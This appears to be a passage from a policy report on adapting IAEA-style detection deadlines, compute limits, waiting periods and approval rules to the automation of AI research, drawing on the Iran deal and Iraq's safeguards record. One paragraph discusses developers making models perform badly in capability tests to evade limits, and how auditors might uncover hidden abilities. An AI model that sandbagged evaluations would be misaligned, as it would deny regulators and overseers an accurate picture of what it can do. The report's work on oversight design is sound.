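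Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, favours an IAEA for AI but thinks the AI equivalent of nuclear breakout time could fall anywhere in a very wide range. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025), he describes an agency that would know where the biggest data centres are, inspect them, and audit the AI systems there. He counts nuclear breakout time from the decision to build a weapon until the state has one. For AI, he writes that "we just don't know yet" how long the equivalent would be. Some "very specific but important change" could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, while the most dangerous activities might take months or more.

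If dangerous acceleration could follow the trigger within hours, inspections would be useless as a warning. In the earlier example, reporting and response alone took 44 days, and even if the overseer cut both to a day, the warning would come too late.

The best reply is to start counting from an earlier step. The IAEA counts from the diversion of the material rather than from the assembly of the weapon, which might be quick. An AI overseer could likewise count from the day a developer began to build a system of research agents, or acquired the computing power to run it. Brundage mentions that a company might disable a safety feature because it was slowing down an automated research loop. The company might do that in seconds, but it would probably have needed months to build the loop.

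However, the earlier the trigger, the more often the overseer would investigate a developer that posed no danger. Many companies build research agents and buy computing power, and most of them may never come close to dangerous acceleration. Starting earlier also helps only if the developer still has to pass through a slow step that inspectors can see, such as extracting plutonium from spent fuel in the nuclear case. A developer that already has the agents and the computing power may have no slow step left.

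The interval would also change as algorithms improved. Kamel (2024) points out in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that a significant quantity of computing power "will always be a moving target" for this reason. The nuclear quantities, by contrast, stay the same from year to year. Suppose that a serious violation needs 100,000 chips today and that better algorithms halve this number every year. After three years, 12,500 chips would be enough. By Baker's formula for chip inspections, inspectors would then have to examine about 460,000 chips a year instead of 58,000 to keep a 90 per cent chance of finding the violation.

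An overseer could respond by revising the estimate regularly or by basing inspections on growth, as Anthropic once did with its evaluations. Either method requires current information about improvements in algorithms. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies, so the overseer would need access to that data before setting the deadline.

### Automating research breaks no rule

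By Baker's count, all but ten states have promised in treaties not to acquire nuclear weapons, and a state that diverts plutonium breaks that promise. Missing material therefore suggests a violation, although inspectors first look for an innocent explanation. Baker says they may request more information or repeat their measurements, and the operator sometimes shuts down a process line so that they can recount the stock.

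AI developers have made no comparable promise. The leading companies openly aim to automate their research, so an inspector who found AI agents running most of a developer's experiments might only confirm what the company had announced. Detection also loses much of its deterrent effect, because a company has no reason to fear exposure for something it does lawfully and in public.

A law could solve part of this problem by forbidding concealment. Developers could automate as much of their research as they liked but would have to report specified changes within a set number of days. A late or false report would be a violation, and the risk of detection would deter developers from hiding changes. Nuclear agreements partly work this way, since a state may run reactors and enrichment plants if it declares them and accepts inspection.

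Almost all of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency measures, including some who opposed red lines. One preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring because people could then make informed decisions as the technology developed. But existing laws would need to change. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, current reporting requirements either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report.

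A duty to report does not determine what an overseer should do when a developer honestly reports a lawful change. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a scheme modelled on the IAEA must specify what its inspectors would attest, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how the response would escalate. Under such a scheme, a report that agents had taken over most experiments might first lead to more frequent inspections. The overseer could restrict the research later if the inspections revealed a problem. It would need legal authority for both steps before the report arrived, because a legislature might take longer to act than the whole interval.

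People who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to do. In his June 2025 essay, written during the bombing of Iran, Brundage observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country's nuclear programme, but the agency's credibility hadn't prevented the conflict.

### Copied models and material accounts

Material accountancy works because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, so removing it leaves a gap in the accounts. But copying a trained model leaves the original where it was. Suppose a developer starts the year with one model, receives none, ships none and ends the year with one. The accounts would balance even if a second copy were running in another country.

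Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for a technology that is intangible and partly open-source. Horowitz and Kahn add that people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on scarce materials. They consider computing power the closest equivalent to those materials, but not close enough. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale. Chinese companies may in time learn to make comparable chips, and more efficient algorithms could reduce the need for them.

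Copying is a smaller problem for research automation than it may be for other dangers of AI. A thief might use one stolen model to plan an attack, but automating a large research programme would also require enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly points out that although a trained model may be intangible, developing the most advanced models takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy.

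*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that advanced chips, like nuclear material, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain. An overseer could therefore keep accounts of them. Brundage expects chips to be easier to monitor than nuclear material. Only one company, TSMC in Taiwan, holds the key position in making advanced chips, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, holds the key position in making the machines TSMC uses. By comparison, nine states have nuclear weapons.

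But an inventory of chips doesn't show what they are being used for. A developer could use the same chips to serve customers one day and run research agents the next, without moving anything. In *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, Schwab (2026) asks whether the triggers in nuclear agreements differ from those in agreements on chemical and biological weapons, and whether the nuclear design could transfer to AI. Schwab describes AI as lacking "adequate physical inspectability". This is a serious problem for a deadline, because the overseer needs to detect a change in the work, which may not involve any change in the equipment.

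Brundage calls a version of this the "last mile" problem. He thinks inspectors could follow the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find it much harder to follow the top hundred, or to learn whether a company had switched off a safety feature. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector must be as capable as the operator to check an AI system's capabilities, but not to check physical material. Brundage suggests that trustworthy "AI auditors" could help human inspectors, though he doesn't think anyone knows how well this would work.

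Krawec objects that critics usually reject the nuclear model at a high, organisational level, and that several of the IAEA's tools don't depend on measuring material. Analysts can search public sources and developers can report voluntarily, no matter how many copies of a model exist. The objection that models can be copied is therefore strong against keeping accounts of models, but much weaker against chip inventories and other sources of information.

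### Objections that apply to every deadline

A regulator that inspected every 180 days only because that suited its staff would face most of the same difficulties. Its inspectors would need to know what to look for and could still miss a hidden system, and the regulator would need some authority to act on what they found. These are objections to relying on detection, and the regulator couldn't avoid them by refusing to estimate the time to dangerous acceleration.

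A regulator could partly work around the lack of a fixed threshold by asking developers to report every month how much of their AI research is automated, without deciding in advance which level mattered. It would still have to decide whether a month was short enough, which would require some idea of how much could go wrong between two reports.

Uncertainty about the interval is the only objection specific to deriving a deadline from it. A very short interval would make any deadline unworkable, whether derived or arbitrary. If the interval is merely unknown, a critic can accept regular inspections but still reject any claim to have calculated how often they should happen.

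### A rough estimate or an arbitrary number

The usual reply to that critic is that a rough, cautious estimate is better than a number chosen for convenience. Caution is practical in the nuclear case because the ranges are narrow. An agency that planned for the short end of the range for low enriched uranium would need at most four times as many inspections as one that planned for the long end. Brundage's possibilities, however, run from less than an hour to months. Three months is more than 2,000 times as long as one hour, so planning for the shortest possibility would require an impossible number of inspections. The overseer would have to exclude some of the shorter times, and without evidence for doing so, its deadline would again be arbitrary.

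An overseer could instead assign probabilities to several intervals. Suppose it assigns a 20 per cent chance to dangerous acceleration coming 30 days after the trigger, a 30 per cent chance to 90 days, and a 50 per cent chance to 365 days. Reporting and response take 44 days, as before, and every inspection succeeds. The table shows the chance that each schedule would always leave enough time for a pause.

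| Time between inspections | Inspections a year | Chance that the schedule is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | 50 per cent |
| 46 days | 8 | 80 per cent |
| 10 days | 37 | 80 per cent |

Even a rough estimate is useful here, because it gives the overseer information that a regulator who simply picked 180 days would lack. The overseer learns that six more inspections a year would bring a large improvement, that another 29 on top of those would bring no further improvement, and that no schedule would help in the remaining 20 per cent of cases.

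The conclusion depends heavily on the intervals, which nobody has observed, but not much on their probabilities. If the middle case were 60 days instead of 90, inspections every 46 days would be no better than inspections every 180 days, and the overseer would need one every 16 days. If the overseer thought the 30-day case twice as likely and the 365-day case correspondingly less likely, inspections every 46 days would still be as good as inspections every 10 days.

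A weak estimate can also gain more authority than it deserves and stay in use as long as SAGSI's provisional numbers have. An AI overseer could reduce this risk by publishing the full range of its estimates, the evidence for each, and a date on which the deadline would lapse unless renewed. With those precautions, a rough estimate is better than an arbitrary number whenever some evidence rules out the very short intervals. Without such evidence, the main thing the overseer learns from the calculation is that it can't rely on detection.

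Nuclear negotiators have sometimes lengthened a short interval. Brundage describes how the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to freeze the country's nuclear potential, which gave it a breakout time of about a year. The limits were meant to give other governments enough time to negotiate if Iran began to move towards a weapon.

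## The case for slowing the process or requiring approval first

If reporting and response take 44 days and dangerous acceleration could arrive in 30, an overseer gains nothing by inspecting more often. Some authors conclude that rules should make the dangerous step take longer or require approval first. The arithmetic behind the Iran agreement shows how limits on equipment and material add days.

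### How the 2015 agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time

Iran concluded the nuclear agreement with the United States, five other powers and the European Union in July 2015. Breakout time here means the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a weapon, not the time to build the weapon. The American government estimated that the agreement's limits would lengthen it from two or three months to about a year.

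Breakout time depended mainly on how much enriched uranium Iran already had and how fast its centrifuges could enrich more. For ten years, Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, about half the number it had been running. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process) at that level. This amount contains about 203 kg of uranium. Iran had previously held several tonnes.

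Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. A rough estimate of breakout time is

breakout time = work still to do ÷ work the centrifuges can do in a year.

If a weapon needs one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, a state that starts from natural uranium needs about 5,360 units of enrichment work to produce that amount at weapon grade, or 90 per cent. A state that starts from uranium at 3.67 per cent needs only about 1,460 units, but it also needs about 840 kg of that uranium. These figures assume that the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the first case and 0.7 per cent in the second. One of Iran's old centrifuges does roughly 0.9 units a year.

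Before the agreement, about 10,000 working centrifuges could do 9,000 units a year, and the stock was more than large enough. Iran would have needed 1,460/9,000 of a year, or about two months. Under the agreement, the permitted 203 kg would have supplied only 24 per cent of the material. Iran would have had to make the other 76 per cent from natural uranium, so the total work would have been

0.24 × 1,460 + 0.76 × 5,360 ≈ 4,420 units.

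The 5,060 permitted centrifuges could do about 4,550 units a year, so this would have taken just under 12 months. The table shows why the negotiators wanted both limits.

| | Stock of several tonnes | Stock of 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 centrifuges | 2 months | 6 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges | 4 months | 12 months |

Critics disputed the one-year estimate, and some put breakout at only a few months. Iran kept the centrifuges it had removed in storage, under seal. If it had quickly reinstalled enough to have 10,000 running, breakout would have taken about six months. The estimate depends even more on the amount of uranium needed for a weapon. If Cochran is right that the significant quantity should be about eight times smaller, the permitted stock alone would have been enough, and breakout would have taken about two weeks. Defenders of the estimate could answer that reinstalling thousands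 of machines takes time, that inspectors would have noticed, and that Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into a weapon.

The limits also made slow procedures more tolerable. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, the agreement allowed up to 24 days to settle the dispute. That is about 40 per cent of a two-month breakout time but only 7 per cent of a year-long one. At the declared enrichment plant, where Iran could have broken out fastest, inspectors could visit daily and had instruments that monitored enrichment continuously.

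The extra time lasted only while Iran kept to the limits. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Its breakout time fell to weeks, and inspectors have been unable to verify its stock of enriched uranium since 2025.

### Limits on computing power for research

The closest AI equivalent to removing centrifuges is to reduce the computing power, or compute, that developers may use to make their models more capable. This would increase the time to dangerous acceleration without changing reporting or response. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which Lifland and three colleagues published in August 2026, describes one such scheme. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just called for tools to "pace" automated AI development.

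AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that the US government require each leading company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities research. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the split. Because the auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, the companies would also have to publish the results of their safety work and most of its code. If a company used its safety share to improve its models, its competitors could then read that research.

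The group assumes that some of the safety work would still improve capabilities, by as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, so capabilities research would get the equivalent of 10 per cent. If a developer had been using 60 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and progress slowed in proportion, an interval of 90 days would become 540 days. Progress would probably slow by less, since the developer would drop its least useful experiments first. Even if the pace only halved, the interval would grow to 180 days, and inspections could be 136 days apart instead of 46.

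But the delay may come at the wrong stage. According to AI Futures Project, a constant percentage limit causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, but delay would be more valuable later, when progress is riskier and AI systems can help more with safety. An overseer that starts counting at a high level of automation might find that most of the delay has already happened.

The limit also needs its own trigger. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. It also considers waiting for that point risky, because more dangerous milestones may have passed by the time everyone agrees it has arrived. Its members disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all support trying milder limits immediately.

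### Waiting periods between models

A government could instead let developers train new models but make them wait before using those models for AI research. AI Futures Project suggests a wait of nine months from the end of training, as an alternative to the limits on compute. Suppose a developer can build a new model in two months with the help of its latest one. Without a waiting period, each model could help build the next one straight away, so the feedback loop would take two months. A nine-month wait would lengthen the loop to at least 11 months. Developers would continue their research in the meantime, but with older models.

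Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a shorter wait in November 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he suggested an initial 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable model to develop later models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it.

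The 44 days for reporting and response in the earlier example are a benchmark for comparing these periods. The table assumes the worst case, in which dangerous acceleration begins on the first day the developer may use the model for research.

| Waiting period | Time left for detection |
|---|---|
| Nine months | About 230 days |
| 90 days | 46 days |
| 60 days | 16 days |
| 14 days | None (30 days too short) |

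Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting on its successor. The delay is useful if the company's own staff are watching and can act within days, but a two-week wait would be of little use to an outside overseer that needed 44 days.

Waiting periods partly solve the problem of when to start counting. The automation of research is gradual, but a training run ends on a date that a developer can record and an auditor can check. Amodei's version depends more on judgement, because someone has to decide which models are "much more capable".

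A wait also slows developers more when it is more needed. If AI research is improving models quickly, a nine-month-old model is far behind the latest one, but if self-improvement turns out to be weak, the old model is nearly as good and the rule has little effect. AI Futures Project therefore thinks that people who doubt the danger may still accept the rule. However, auditors would have to recognise when a model was assisting AI research, and developers could exploit an exemption for safety work by labelling capabilities research as safety work.

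### Approval before the next step

Limits and waiting periods give an overseer more time to react. Under an approval rule, a developer may not proceed until an agency has examined its model, so a slow examination delays the developer instead of using up the time available for a response. The inspection interval, reporting lag and response time then matter only if a developer proceeds without permission.

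In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He hoped slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call this a proposal for "capability checkpoints".

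Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation that included a rule of this kind. According to Diario TI, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability levels without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He proposes no specific levels and would leave them to a qualified agency, so the difficulty of choosing a threshold remains. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

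Bodkin and colleagues would make permission depend on whether the developer's staff understand their own work. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they failed, development of that piece would stop until they had corrected the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. If staff couldn't explain 10 per cent of the work, 22 audits would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. These audits come close to testing for dangerous acceleration directly, because people who no longer understand the research can't oversee it. But nobody has yet tried them at a leading AI company, and a team could understand its work and still build something dangerous.

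The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers consider a halt the only acceptable way to deal with the risk that AI takes control from humans. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It sets rules by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

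- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they need neither.

The ban would cover training runs as large as those of some existing models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these could make small training runs dangerous. It aims to stop progress, possibly for decades, before AI can automate AI research, so there would be no interval to measure as long as everyone complied.

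To slow violators, the draft treaty includes a limit similar to the one on Iran's centrifuges. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations but about four years to reach 10²⁴. A violator with 1,600 hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ in about two weeks. The safety margin therefore depends on finding hidden chips, and the treaty would rely on purchase records, power consumption, intelligence services and whistleblowers to do so.

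### Information and warning

Approval rules need a way to catch a developer that proceeds without approval. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow them to be monitored. He argues that detecting a prohibited run after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". Governments would learn of the violation too late to prevent the result.

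The deadline for detecting a training run is stricter than the nuclear one because no slow step, such as assembling a weapon, follows the end of training. A developer can copy a finished model within hours, so the overseer has to detect the run and stop it before training ends.

Daley wants attestation during training, in which chips produce cryptographic evidence of how they are being used without revealing the details of the work. He also wants a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity and consequences agreed in advance, such as tighter inspections or loss of market access. Suppose a prohibited run takes 60 days. If attestation reveals it within a day, a challenge takes the 24 days the Iran agreement allowed, and stopping the run takes another 30, the overseer stops it on day 55. Inspectors who visited every three months could easily arrive after the model was complete.

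Attestation shortens the detection lag, while the challenge procedure and agreed consequences shorten the response. Daley thus tries to speed up oversight, while others want to slow the research. The two approaches work well together, since slower research gives even a fast overseer a larger margin for mistakes. But attestation covers only the chips that produce it, so it would not reveal a hidden cluster.

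### Benefits lost and rivals left free

Slowing research delays its benefits. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures and abundant robotic labour as possible gains from faster progress. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity worries that fear of self-improvement could lead to policies that damage medicine, economic growth and national security by treating any use of AI to improve AI as harmful. The same writer supports laws that keep humans in control of how companies develop new models, so the disagreement is about how broad the rules should be.

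The proposals would require very different sacrifices. Under the limits on compute, companies could still sell access to existing models and would have more computing power for it. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, suggests thresholds that would shift resources from risky research into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. A ban lasting decades would require much larger sacrifices. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful capabilities, burdening industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead, but they consider the danger large enough to justify this.

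Others think Amodei's version does too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to it by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for such a ban.

Competition limits how much time one country can gain by acting alone. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, partly because they now learn from American models. Scher and colleagues estimate around six months. An American rule could therefore add perhaps a year before the overseer had to worry about developers outside its jurisdiction. An international agreement could add much more, but it would take longer to negotiate and require stronger verification.

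### Better algorithms and exposed secrets

Kamel's "moving target" problem also applies to limits on training. If better algorithms halved the compute needed every year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would match a present-day run of 4 × 10²⁴, the estimated scale of DeepSeek-R1. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but a few people working on an algorithm would be much harder to detect than a data centre. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges how difficult it would be to verify compliance. Daley adds that a finished model can sometimes gain new abilities without a new training run if developers give it more computing power to reason with.

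Regulators could measure what models can do and tighten the limits when progress is too fast, but this would give developers a reason to make their models perform badly in tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on research tasks, which may reveal hidden abilities, and by having AI systems review the developer's work. Developers could also evade a limit on compute by asking an outside company to generate training data. The group would forbid developers to buy such data or to train on their customers' data, which would give auditors two more rules to enforce.

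Closer monitoring exposes more secrets. Data that reveal a prohibited training run can also show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, or how a company organises its research. Daley describes a cycle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave the other side doubting compliance, and the other side demands more intrusive checks. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over whether to allow seven or three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty they eventually signed left out underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

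Daley proposes that engineers design monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected side check what the inspectors have collected. This approach is unproven against a hostile state. Secrecy already limits outside evaluation within a single country. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, AI companies that had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees gave them less, partly to protect intellectual property.

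### Limits that developers could break in a day

The limits on Iran gained time even against a government that intended to break them, because it would first have had to reinstall its centrifuges and enrich a great deal of uranium. A limit on how a developer uses its chips would gain little time against a developer that intended to break it, because the developer would already have the chips, models and agents. Suppose dangerous acceleration would take 90 days at full speed and 540 days under the limit. A developer that secretly returned to full speed early on could reach it in little more than 90 days, so its overseer would need to check compliance about every 46 days, as often as without the limit.

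A waiting period has the same weakness. If a developer puts a new model to work on research the day after training ends, the nine months are lost. Both rules slow a developer that obeys them, and they give auditors a clear violation to look for instead of a vague change in the research. But an overseer can count the added time as warning only if it can detect cheating quickly.

Physical limits would be more like Iran's. The treaty's 16-chip rule would force a violator to gather hardware, and buying or moving thousands of chips takes time and may attract attention. For international agreements, AI Futures Project recommends developing ways to refit data centres so that their chips can run existing models but not train new ones. To resume training, a developer would have to undo the changes or find other chips, which would give the overseer time to notice and respond.

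Physical limits also create a risk if an agreement collapses. AI Futures Project warns that chips kept out of capabilities research during a long slowdown could drive a very fast acceleration once the agreement ended. The chips would still be available, like the centrifuges that Iran kept in storage.

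## Whether the nuclear deadlines have worked

Even with limits and approval rules, inspectors must still detect violations in time. The IAEA has worked to deadlines for doing this since the late 1970s, so its record offers some evidence on whether such deadlines work.

There appears to be no public case of a state with a comprehensive agreement secretly taking a full significant quantity from its declared material, but this record is hard to interpret. Inspections may have deterred some governments, but most probably never wanted a weapon, and nobody would know about a perfectly concealed diversion. Better evidence comes from the schedules the agency based on its goals, the arguments over its numbers, and its experience in Iraq and Iran.

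### From goals to inspection schedules

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA drew up the Safeguards Criteria, which set out which checks inspectors should make at each type of plant, how often, and how thoroughly. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA explains that under the Criteria, conversion times determine how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion.

Inspectors attended the yearly stocktaking and made interim visits, usually on dates the state knew in advance. Under the model agreement, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may make some visits without notice.

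A state that knows when inspectors are coming could hide missing material by borrowing from another plant. Suppose two plants each hold ten identical fuel assemblies and the state has removed three from the first. It can bring three over from the second before the inspectors arrive, then return them before the second plant is inspected. The inspectors would count ten assemblies at each plant, although only 17 are left. To prevent this, they can visit both plants at the same time, or choose dates at random and arrive at short notice.

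The model agreement also limits how much inspecting the agency may do. It measures effort in person-days, each of which allows one inspector up to eight hours at a site. A reactor or a sealed store may receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the limit is

30 × √*L* person-days a year,

where *L* is roughly the plant's stock or yearly throughput of plutonium in kilograms, whichever is larger. The limit never falls below 450. A plant with 900 kg could therefore receive 900 person-days, enough for two inspectors every day.

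These limits leave little room for shorter deadlines at small sites. If the earlier store of 100 cans is sealed between visits, 50 person-days are enough for two inspectors to make monthly two-day visits, but not for weekly visits, because even one inspector visiting one day a week would use 52. At such a site, the agency could not have matched the shortest conversion time for plutonium, seven days, without relying on cameras and seals between visits.

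The IAEA also used the Criteria to evaluate its own work. According to the 2001 glossary, it counted its goal for a plant as fully attained if inspectors had satisfied all the relevant Criteria and had resolved in time every anomaly involving a significant quantity or more. The agency could attain its goals at every declared plant in a country without learning anything about an undeclared one.

### Cochran's objections

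Cochran accepts the estimate that a prepared state could turn metal into weapon parts in 7–10 days, citing the history of Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. He calculates that the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge had not produced enough uranium for the bomb before about 14 July 1945. The last finished parts left for the Pacific on the morning of 26 July. Allowing two days for transport from Oak Ridge, he concludes that the Los Alamos laboratory made those parts in nine days or less.

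A one-month goal is three to four times as long as that. But Cochran also considers a month too short for diplomacy. He argues that the IAEA's staff would not have time to prepare a report for the Board, and the Board would not have time to report to the Security Council, before the state had its weapon.

More frequent inspections would solve only part of this problem. If plutonium oxide takes a week to convert, even an inspector stationed permanently at the store could give governments at most a week's warning. Cochran thinks a week is realistic and the IAEA's upper figure of three weeks is too long, because a small shielded laboratory could turn several significant quantities of plutonium compounds into metal within a few days.

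His proposal to cut the significant quantities by a factor of about eight is based on estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, which vary with the designers' skill and the size of the explosion. A highly capable state could make a one-kiloton weapon, much smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, with 1 kg of plutonium. A state with low technical capability would need 3 kg for the same explosion and 6 kg for one of 20 kilotons. The IAEA's 8 kg is therefore eight times too high for a highly capable state that wants a one-kiloton weapon, but only a third too high for a low-capability state that wants a 20-kiloton one. Part of that smaller difference could be an allowance for processing losses.

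The choice greatly affects how many of the 100 cans the inspectors would have to check for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy, as the table shows.

| Plutonium a state would need to take | Source of the figure | Cans to check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | IAEA significant quantity | 25 |
| 6 kg | Low capability, 20 kilotons | 32 |
| 3 kg | Low capability, 1 kiloton | 54 |
| 1 kg | High capability, 1 kiloton | 90 |

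Cochran also doubts that yearly material balances can detect slow diversion at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. He puts the measurement gap there at about 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput. A pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium, so its gap would be 4–8 kg a year, or up to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times as large. He estimates that a state with one of these could take a significant quantity in about a month without inspectors detecting it, unless somebody informed them.

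Cochran argues that the conversion time for low enriched uranium could be weeks to months, while the goal is one year. He calculates that a state that diverted fresh reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent would need only about 900 units of enrichment work to produce one significant quantity, if it was willing to waste much of the fuel. Starting from natural uranium would take about 5,400 units, so a secret plant using diverted fuel could be much smaller. Cochran cites an estimate by the analyst Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant able to do 5,000 units a year would cover about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power.

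Inspectors also visited less often than the goals required. Cochran attributes this to the agency's limited resources and to resistance from member states. He recommends setting each goal at the short end of the conversion time, but he doesn't believe this would be enough. His main conclusion is that states without nuclear weapons should not have enrichment plants, sizeable reprocessing plants or a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are the plants and materials for which no detection deadline could give enough warning.

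### Guidelines and deterrence

One reply to Cochran is that SAGSI offered its numbers only as provisional guidelines, so he expects more of them than SAGSI did. Planners needed some interval to allocate a limited number of inspectors, and setting one month for plutonium and one year for low enriched uranium at least sent more inspectors to the more dangerous material.

Another reply is that inspectors don't always have to arrive before the weapon parts are ready, because a high enough risk of discovery can deter a state. This reply is weak if the state knows the inspection dates, because it can remove material the day after a visit, as in the plutonium oxide example, and finish the parts before the next visit.

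Random visits make the reply stronger. Suppose inspectors come once every 30 days on average, on dates that the state can't predict, and have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the loss at each visit. By the formula for random inspections, the chance that they notice it before the conversion is complete is

1 − exp(−0.9 × 7/30) ≈ 19 per cent

if the work takes one week, and about 47 per cent if it takes three. The number of visits is the same as before. A risk of 19 per cent might deter a government that has a lot to lose, but it might not deter one that already expects sanctions or war.

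### The American debate on timely warning

American lawmakers set a more demanding test in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. It applies when another country wants to reprocess nuclear fuel under American control, or send it elsewhere for reprocessing. Before agreeing, officials must judge that approval would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give the greatest weight to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, "well in advance" of when that country could turn the material into a weapon.

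Timely detection is not the same as timely warning, which depends on how long governments have left to act:

warning time = time needed to make a weapon − time taken to detect the diversion.

If a state needs only the IAEA's conversion time to make a weapon, an inspector who only just meets a goal gives no warning for any type of material, because each goal is at least as long as the top of the conversion range. Assembling the weapon would take more time and so add some warning, but not much if the state had prepared as thoroughly as the IAEA assumes.

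Officials and critics disagreed about what could count as warning. Critics, including Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide who had helped write the Act, argued that the test was technical. On this reading, separated plutonium could hardly ever pass, because a prepared state could use it in a weapon within weeks. Reagan administration officials argued that they could also consider political facts, such as a country's alliances and its non-proliferation record. A stable ally would probably show signs of a policy change long before it diverted any material.

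The political reading prevailed in practice. Under an agreement that took effect in 1988, the United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American-origin fuel for 30 years. The officials' argument was reasonable as a prediction about Japan, but it replaced a question about chemistry, which inspectors could help to answer, with a judgement about a government's future intentions. It also made the law's test much easier for a friendly country to pass.

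### Iraq's reactor fuel and hidden plants

Iraq came close to testing the schedule directly. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government ordered a crash programme to make a weapon from the fuel of research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the fuel, which contained more than 30 kg of highly enriched uranium. All of it was under safeguards, and inspectors visited about twice a year.

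The inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990 and found it in place. Iraq planned to cut up the fuel, extract the uranium chemically, and have enough for a weapon by about April 1991, roughly when the next inspection was due. Bombing by the American-led coalition stopped the work in January. The IAEA learned of the plan only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had directed Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

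The IAEA visited Iraq every six months, much less often than its goals of one month for fresh highly enriched uranium and three months for irradiated fuel. However, those goals concerned the removal of at least a significant quantity, defined as 25 kg of uranium-235, and Iraq's fresh fuel contained only about 11 kg (14 kg of uranium at 80 per cent). Iraq intended to combine it with irradiated fuel. Under the smaller quantities that Cochran favours, the fresh fuel alone would have been well above the threshold.

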